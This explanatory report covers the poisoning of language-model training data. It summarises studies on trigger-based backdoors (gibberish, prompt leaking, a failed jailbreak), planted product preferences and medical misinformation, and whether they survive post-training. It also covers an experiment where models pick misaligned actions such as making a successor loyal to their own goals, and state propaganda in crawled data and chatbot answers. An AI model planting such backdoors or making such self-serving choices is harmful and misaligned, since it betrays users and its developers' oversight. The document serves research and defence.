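The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. Since developers train larger models on more data, that assumption implied larger models were harder to poison.

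The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each model's training data and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

The poisoned documents were designed to create a backdoor whose effect was harmless and easy to measure. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless whenever the trigger is present. A site owner might use it to stop assistants from using the site's pages in their answers.

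The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A perplexity of 50 means the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of an even choice among 50 tokens. The researchers compared each model's output after 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

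With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at all four model sizes, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet poisoning it took no more documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

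The training curves in Anthropic's account of the study suggest why 100 documents were too few. In the two largest models, perplexity stayed flat until the model had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then climbed steeply. The models reached that point about a quarter of the way through training with 500 poisoned documents and around halfway with 250. The runs with 100 ended just short of it.

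Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different behaviour. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack had similar success rates after the same number of poisoned examples, however much clean text came in between. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

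### Why a fixed count makes poisoning cheaper

Suppose an attack needs a fixed share ρ of a dataset with T tokens, and each poisoned document has L tokens. The attacker then has to place ρT/L documents. If the smallest model's share of 0.0035 percent were the true requirement, with documents of 1,680 tokens, the numbers would be:

| Training data | Documents needed at a fixed share | Documents needed at a fixed count |
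|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | about 5,400 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens | about 208,000 | 250, if the pattern holds |

Larger datasets automatically protect models if an attack requires poisoning a fixed share of the data, but not if it requires only a fixed number of documents. In the second case, c in the gain formula stays the same while N grows, because more people use the newer model. The chance r may grow too, since a developer who trains on more of the web is more likely to pick up any given page.

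The last row of the table is an extrapolation. Souly and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, but developers now train on trillions of tokens. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues. The later experiments by Graf and colleagues can't resolve this because their models had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

Anthropic also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it appears to, because their main difficulty is reliably getting documents into the training data, not the number of documents they need. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer instead of adding others.

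Graf and colleagues used the target of 250 documents in their estimate for comment sections, but their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, 3 percent of what Souly and colleagues used. If the number of tokens matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus and would have to try posting on more than six million pages. Neither study tested which of the two matters.

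Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this step, the rewriting removed the denial-of-service poison, which is meant to make a model produce gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. So the behaviour that needs the fewest documents is also one of the easiest for a developer to remove unintentionally.

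Nor does a fixed count apply to every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked how much worse a model becomes in general when part of its data is corrupt. They trained pairs of models that differed only in the poisoned share ε and compared their perplexity P on clean text:

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

Here the damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. This is surprising, because a simple argument gives a = 2. A small share of poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The loss is flat at the best fit to clean data, like the bottom of a bowl, so a small move raises it only in proportion to ε², and ten times as much poison should do a hundred times as much damage.

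Halder and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Ignoring extreme values loses some of that information, but relying on them gives the poison more influence. The best compromise depends on ε, which produces fractional exponents. If q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, with a higher q meaning fewer of them, then a = q/(q + 2) when the number of features grows in step with the data, and a = 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. For q = 4, these exponents are 2/3 and 3/2. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 1,000 would then reduce the damage by a factor of 100 in the first case and more than 30,000 in the second.

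Dataset growth still offers some protection against an actor like Poison Fountain, which wants models to become worse in general, because a fixed amount of bad text becomes a smaller share of a larger corpus and does less harm. A larger corpus does not weaken a backdoor in this way, at least in the range that Souly and colleagues tested.

### False claims and product preferences

Companies that try to influence a chatbot want it to recommend their products, and few gain anything from making it produce gibberish. Propagandists want it to repeat a claim. Either goal probably takes a different number of poisoned documents than a backdoor does. A backdoor's made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so no clean documents counteract the poisoned ones. A false claim about a well-known subject competes with every accurate page on that subject, and a larger dataset usually contains more of those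 pages. The number of poisoned documents needed may therefore grow with the dataset for false claims, even if it doesn't for triggers.

The best-known experiment on false claims, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset for training language models. Replacing 0.001 percent of the training tokens with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to a summary for physicians by the hospital system NYU Langone.

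That share is about six times the one that sufficed for gibberish in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in a dataset of 100 billion tokens it is still only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Assuming text from a language model costs $5 per million tokens, an attacker could produce that much misinformation for $5, and enough for a dataset of 2 trillion tokens for $100. These figures cover only the writing. The researchers substituted the text directly, so their result does not show how hard it would be to get it past a crawler and filters.

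Outsiders would also find some training data harder to reach. The supplement to the medical study counts medical terms in The Pile by source. Most come from PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers and abstracts, where an outsider cannot simply post a comment. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent subjects, while the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. An attacker would presumably find it easier to mislead a model about an obscure drug than about high blood pressure because fewer other texts discuss the drug, which is also why four texts were enough for bixonimania.

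In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoned training data could make models favour one product or factual answer over another. They chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Nile is longer than the Yangtze. For each pair they wrote 50 questions, used 40 in poisoned documents that always favoured one side, and kept 10 for testing. In the factual comparisons, that side was always wrong. The poisoned documents made up 100 million of the 100 billion training tokens, or 0.1 percent. Models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters became more likely to favour the planted side, without needing a trigger in the prompt.

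Graf and colleagues repeated the product test with three pairs of companies, including Boeing and Airbus, and with text that looked more like ordinary comments. They trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 percent of the training data poisoned. The preference for the planted company was about equally strong at every model size, especially at the higher shares.

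This last result is evidence against simply applying the fixed count to preferences. The largest model in the series was trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest, and since the share of poison was the same, on about 20 times as much poison. If only the count mattered, the largest model should have shown a stronger preference. The preference may instead have depended on the share, or the smaller models may already have learned all they could from 40 handwritten examples repeated throughout training. An experiment that holds the count fixed while the dataset grows, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish, would distinguish between these explanations.

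Both preference studies also define success more loosely than a seller would. They count poisoning as successful if the model gives a sentence that favours one company a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. A model that moves from 49 to 51 percent passes this test, although hardly any customer would get a different answer. The studies therefore don't show whether d in the gain formula is large or tiny.

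### Whether poison survives post-training

Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers and often direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives a realistic version of these steps. Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to answer that question.

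Besides the planted preferences, they tested three backdoors, each with 0.1 percent of the training data poisoned. One made the model produce gibberish. Another made it repeat everything in its prompt, which could expose private instructions. The third, a jailbreak, was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They wrote the poisoned documents in the conversation formats of five other models, since an outsider would not know which format the developer uses.

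The gibberish backdoor survived both SFT and DPO, and in some models the trigger turned every answer into gibberish. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived, and in models with more than a billion parameters it extracted more of the prompt than a handcrafted request did from clean models. The planted preferences and false facts also remained measurable.

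The jailbreak attack failed. After safety training, the poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers, though the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Backdoors had survived safety training in earlier work, but those researchers had inserted them by fine-tuning a finished model, which an outsider cannot do. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on about 5 percent of the usual data, may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. The failure is therefore only limited reassurance for developers of stronger models.

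Because pre-training is expensive, they looked for the smallest effective dose only with gibberish. The effect was clear at 0.001 percent (a million tokens) and above, but not at 100,000 tokens, the next lower dose they tried. This fits well with Souly and colleagues' results, in which about 168,000 tokens failed and 420,000 succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1 percent of a training dataset. Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the dataset they used, so an attacker who could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia would control almost 0.3 percent of the whole. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 percent of documents, so the same attack would reach about 0.004 percent of them. That might be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but it is far below the share they used to change a model's preferences.

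Planted preferences seem less likely to survive post-training as models grow. Graf and colleagues found that the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its planted preference after SFT, while models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15 percent. A seller relying on these figures would have to reduce the expected shift in the larger models by at least 85 percent. Zhang and colleagues saw preferences persist in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they wrote their poison as conversations, which resemble post-training text more closely than comments do.

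Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor even without post-training. When Souly and colleagues tried this on the Pythia model, its tendency to switch to German slowly declined. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they had too few cases to say why. Material used early in training may therefore have less effect than material used late, and outsiders cannot choose when their material is used.

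Souly and colleagues did produce a working jailbreak when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service gave the same result. However, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that attacks on this stage require access that ordinary web users lack. It also notes that the pre-training studies all judged what chatbots write, and raises the question of whether poisoned web text could lead an AI agent to carry out an action. An attacker would gain more from making an agent buy something or delete a file than from making a chatbot write a particular sentence.

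### Text about AI systems

Text can also influence a model without promoting any claim or containing a trigger. Pre-training data includes a great deal of text about AI, such as novels about machines that turn on their makers and research papers about deception. Some researchers worry that a model trained to act as an AI assistant will behave like the AI described in such text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of it.

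Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary web data. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, which meant discarding 9.3 percent of the pre-training data, and filled the gap with other text. Two more trained on the ordinary data plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and stories. The AI systems depicted in one set of documents behaved badly, while those in the other set faced the same temptations and behaved well.

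The researchers then presented each model with 4,174 situations and two possible actions. In one, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own goals. The second choice counts as misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developers intend. The synthetic documents covered the situations drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

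| Training text | Situations from articles | Situations from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Positive text had by far the larger effect, which carried over to situations the documents had not covered. Negative text changed nothing on the textbook questions and moved the model to 51 percent on the article questions, about what guessing would give. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run per variant, so a difference of six points might be partly due to chance.

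Post-training reduced the gaps but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, and the one trained with added positive text did so 9 percent of the time. The model trained with extra negative text did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been trained on many examples of it. But when they added negative text only near the end of training, some of the increase in misaligned choices persisted after post-training.

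No single outsider could match these amounts of text. The synthetic documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens per model, roughly 13,000 times as much as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Adding 500 million tokens near the end of training worked almost as well, but only a developer can decide what a model is trained on last. The filtered model is more relevant to outsiders, because its lower score suggests that all the writing about AI combined shifts how models answer such questions, even though one essay makes no visible difference. It is uncertain how far this extends to real behaviour, because the models were small and chose between two written options instead of acting.

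### The experiments compared

| Study | Cost or amount | Reach | Effect | Duration | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, image datasets | $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M | Anyone who downloads the images after the purchase | 1,000 changed images made a model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts | New downloads while the buyer keeps the domain; existing copies indefinitely | Hashes reveal changed files, including harmless changes |
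| Carlini and colleagues, Wikipedia | Editing time; an estimated 6.5% of English articles exposed | Models trained on that snapshot | Not tested | Permanent in the snapshot | Edits remain in the public record |
| Graf and colleagues | About 190,000 pages tried for 250 inclusions | Models trained on Common Crawl | Preference for one of two rival companies | Less than 15% of the shift left after SFT in the larger models | Filters removed planted and natural comments at similar rates |
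| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | Any prompt with the trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | Realistic post-training not tested; a related backdoor weakened with clean training | Normal output without the trigger |
| *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* | 0.001% of tokens; about $5 of writing per 100 billion tokens at the assumed price | Users with medical questions | Greater risk of medical harm | The life of the model version, unless later training removes it | Checking answers against a database of medical facts can expose errors |
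| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of tokens, or 0.001% for gibberish | Prompts with a trigger; for preferences, anyone who asks | Gibberish, leaked prompts, false facts and product preferences, but no jailbreak | Survived SFT and DPO | The gibberish backdoor is invisible without its trigger; product claims read like normal text |
| Halder and colleagues | Damage depends on the poisoned share | All users | Lower general quality | Changes with the length of training | Visible in comparison with a matching clean model |
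| Tice and colleagues | About 1% of tokens, or 5.5 billion | Anyone who uses the model as an assistant | Misaligned choices changed from 45% to 51% or 9% | Positive effect survived post-training; negative effect did so only when added late | Keyword filters find text about AI but also remove much harmless material |

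## State media and propaganda in training data and answers

In the poisoning experiments, researchers put the text into the training data themselves. Governments have published persuasive text on the open web since the web began, and crawlers copy it along with everything else. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces such text from the web to the answers of commercial models. Five of the paper's six studies are about China, and the last compares 37 countries.

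### Chinese state text in training datasets

The researchers started with two collections of "state-coordinated media", their term for news that the state scripted or selected. One held 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers had published on instructions from the central government between 2012 and 2022. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl.

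To compare two documents, they counted the five-word sequences in each and calculated the cosine similarity of the counts:

similarity(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the lists of counts for the two documents. If each document has 100 different sequences and they share 20, the similarity is 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that in 86 percent of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant judged that 95 percent had.

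About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched the state's text. That is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, though the ratio somewhat understates Wikipedia's presence because other sites copy its text too. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, they found 12 times as many matches for the state's text as for Wikipedia's.

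Much of the overlap is political. Documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions matched at rates from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword, while those that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the average rate. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a developer who blocked all of those domains would still keep most of the state's wording, which other sites had copied.

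Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested their models for memorised text. They picked the 1,000 20-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked how closely it reproduced the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word. They did at least as well on these as on phrases typical of other Chinese web text, although the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict. The models had therefore probably seen the phrases in training, but the test doesn't show which sites the phrases came from or whether they changed any answers.

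### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested for such a change directly. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an open model with very little Chinese in its training data, and further trained copies of it on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy received scripted news, another received state-controlled but unscripted news on the same subjects from the same years, and another received ordinary Chinese web text. The researchers then trained all of them to follow instructions in English and asked them 144 political questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

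After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80 percent of questions asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, as did the one trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing shares many tokens with simplified Chinese.

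This is the only study that shows state-scripted text changing a model's answers, because the researchers controlled what each copy was trained on. It doesn't show how large the change is in a commercial model. Every document in the extra training came from a single source, whereas only about one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state media. The articles also came last in training, and later text tends to have more influence. The 80 percent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, even if only slightly.

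### Asking commercial models in two languages

If Chinese state media has influenced commercial models, the models should praise the Chinese government more when users write in Chinese. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that raters could not tell which language had been used. The raters, nine research assistants, judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time on 70 questions about China. They did so 52.8 percent of the time on 191 questions about other subjects, which is close to chance.

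The researchers repeated the test on more models, with a language model as judge. The answer to the Chinese-language question was the more favourable one 68.8 percent of the time for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. Several models also answered more favourably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

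A fifth study used real people's questions, taking 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again favoured China more in Chinese. Of the ChatGPT requests about Chinese politics that the researchers examined, half were for text such as school essays, and 30 percent were for information or opinions.

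Both studies changed only the language of the question, so the language caused the difference. Why it had this effect is less certain. Chinese web text might be more favourable to China than English text even without scripted news, because its writers are mostly Chinese. Censorship would have the same effect by removing criticism. A company might also put less effort into post-training in Chinese.

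In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their official language, so that the country's own media would supply much of the text in that language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language. Where the World Press Freedom Index rated the press as less free, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or more critical.

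This result is a correlation across 37 countries, which differ in more than press freedom. A country with a controlled press may also have a smaller web, or a public that praises its leaders for other reasons. Some checks make these explanations less likely. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the cause isn't simply that some languages produce warmer answers. The pattern also held with other measures of press freedom.

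Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six together. That seems reasonable for China, where they found the text in a dataset and traces of it in commercial models, and showed that it can change a model. For the 37 countries in the sixth study, they have evidence only from the models' answers. The main tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but they have since repeated the memorisation test, the two-language comparison and the cross-national comparison on newer models. Readers can explore those results on a companion website.

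Direct control of a model can have an even larger effect. When Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99 percent of the questions.

Even in English, models seem less willing to criticise restrictive governments than others. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta set up, asked ten commercial models to write critical pamphlets, limericks and similar material about various authorities, as a user in Australia might. According to the Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), Claude agreed to write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but refused for the leaders of China and Saudi Arabia and for Thailand's king. The board could not establish why, but suggested biased training data as one possibility. Companies may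 also have weighed their own legal risks, in which case state media would not explain the refusals.

### Influence that predates language models

Most of the scripted articles appeared before ChatGPT existed and were meant for Chinese citizens. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on language models has so far been indirect and unintentional. Manipulation, as defined here, requires an attempt to move a prediction, so this influence doesn't qualify. The state's extra cost, c in the gain formula, was zero because it had already paid for the articles for other reasons.

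Governments that control their media also have lasting advantages. State outlets rarely need subscription income, so they can leave their articles free for any crawler to copy, while many independent newspapers charge readers or have withdrawn from Common Crawl. Officials can make hundreds of papers use the same phrases, which makes them easier for a model to learn. Critical articles that censors delete never reach a crawl.

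Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest in languages that have little other training text and are spoken mostly in one country. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, they found signs that material other than propaganda can also influence models, in this case public health authorities' own publications. They worry that governments that have influenced models by accident will now try to do it deliberately.

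### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, which began in April 2022 and republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

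The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them. One of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's X accounts averaged 23 followers. The nonprofit concluded that the articles were probably intended for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

The evidence for this intention is circumstantial. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread claims that Dougan invented, but NewsGuard does not say that he runs it. The lack of readers could mean that the network is trying to reach machines, but it could also mean that a contractor is being paid per article.

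*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources. It also found Pravda content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, which did not mention the network's links to Russia. Citing a Pravda site on Wikipedia can get a claim from RT or Sputnik, Russian state outlets under sanctions, past readers and filters that would reject those outlets by name.

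### Why two audits disagreed

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 percent of the time. A team of academics ran its own test the following month and got 5 percent. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published that result in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* under the title *LLMs grooming or data voids?*

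| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4: ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malicious version | 13: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure claims |
| Answers | 450 | 416, from repeated runs in Manchester and Bern |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it, even with a warning to be cautious | Confirming it |
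| Answers that repeated a claim | 151 (33.55%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The prompts explain part of the gap. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed that the false claim was true or were written as if by a malicious user who wanted to spread it, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each type of prompt. If the chatbots had obeyed all 150 malicious prompts and answered the rest correctly, the score would have been 33.33 percent, almost exactly the published figure. But they also got some of the others wrong. For example, when NewsGuard asked a neutral question about whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, a claim based on a staged video, four of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact.

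The scoring rules also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim and advised caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for its scoring rule and for not publishing all its prompts.

The choice of chatbots also affects an audit's results. In the academic audit, Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 percent of its answers and accounted for 14 of the 21 cases. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including smaller products such as Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant. It didn't publish individual scores, so readers can't compare results for the four chatbots that both audits covered. Developers may also have blocked some Pravda sites in the weeks after NewsGuard's report.

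The audits differ much less on how often Pravda sites appeared among the sources (12 and 8 percent), so most of the disagreement is about what the chatbots did with the material. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links in the academic audit, only four used them to support a false claim. Two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, while a third presented the Pravda site as one of the conflicting sources. Only one of the 30 explicitly identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

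Neither percentage measures the network's effect, because Pravda sites copy claims that are already on other sites, and a chatbot might have repeated the same claims without the network. NewsGuard points out that blocking every Pravda site would leave the original sources in place. Its July 2024 audit had already found that chatbots repeated false stories by Dougan 32 percent of the time, citing his fake local news sites as authorities.

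### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites because some subjects lack reliable pages. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions. The links appeared in 14 of 160 answers to the five prompts taken from NewsGuard, and in 20 of 160 answers to the five prompts on obscure claims, such as details of supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They appeared in none of the 96 answers to the three prompts on widely debunked claims.

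The paper presents data voids as an alternative explanation to deliberate grooming. The researchers reason that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, but this one translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the story. They cannot rule out deliberate grooming, however, and their sample was small, with 13 prompts in one language, each asked 32 times.

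But the two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year will land in many data voids without looking for them, and when each article costs almost nothing, it has little reason to choose subjects carefully. The audit shows that such a network can expect results in data voids, where a planted page can have a large d, the change in the probability of an answer. But N, the number of affected answers, is small because few people ask about an invented laboratory in Armenia.

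In October 2026, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reported that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71 percent. GDI wanted an automatic way to probe for state narratives, so it tested only topics that lacked mainstream coverage. The figures don't measure how often ordinary users meet such claims, and they include contested claims as well as false ones. But they show that newer models still depend on whatever pages the search returns.

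News events can create data voids, at least briefly, even on subjects that many people ask about. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that the video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia, and that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. A new accusation has no reliable coverage until journalists have checked it, and during an election campaign that delay may give an attacker enough time.

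### Propaganda in Common Crawl

The audits mostly tested what chatbots find through search. Pravda material may also have entered training data, where the consequences would last longer. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for it in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

The site publishes a sitemap, a file that lists its pages so that crawlers can find them without following links. Many sites that want search traffic do the same, so the sitemap is weak evidence that the owners had language models in mind.

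Even if all 40,000 Pravda pages were in one of the archive's crawls of 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002 percent of it, before any developer filtered it. DFRLab expects the pages to skew future models' answers and cites the finding that 250 documents can create a backdoor. But that finding concerns a made-up trigger, not claims about a subject as widely covered as Ukraine. The pages are more likely to affect answers in languages with little training data.

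DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from the pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that has not been trained as a chatbot, because it continues whatever text it receives. But the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. There is so far no public evidence of Pravda articles in a model's weights.

The researchers did find other state material there. They gave the model the opening of an RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced most of a press release from China's state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War.

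A model can memorise an article without presenting its claims as true. After post-training, a base model that can recite RT's article might still describe the laboratories as a Russian fabrication, just as it could recite a famous speech and describe it critically. DFRLab did not test how an assistant built on the model would answer questions about the laboratories.

Other operations left little or no trace. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, but the model could not reproduce any of the text DFRLab tested. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them, since models memorise mainly text that appears many times.

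Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media through sites resembling independent news outlets. It failed because its sites load their articles with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so it saved pages with no articles on them. Press releases on the same sites used plain HTML, and the model could recite the phone numbers of some of the firms that had issued them. The outcome depended on the choice of web template, which suggests that this operation, at least, wasn't designed with crawlers in mind.

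### Government contracts to influence assistants

The intention behind one campaign is on record because American law requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register and file their contracts with the Department of Justice. Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former presidential campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025 to work on behalf of Israel, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025). The advertising group Havas acted as intermediary, and the contract was worth $6 million until the end of the year.

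Responsible Statecraft reported that the services listed in the contract included the "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Neither the company nor Israeli officials have formally defined "GPT framing", according to IBTimes UK's *Israel Pays Trump's Ex-Campaign Chief $46.5M to Shape What ChatGPT Says* (2026). Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner for *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging* that he was using the websites to influence search engines and chatbots. He said he was correcting false claims by Iran and that it was ethical to make sure AI systems had accurate information.

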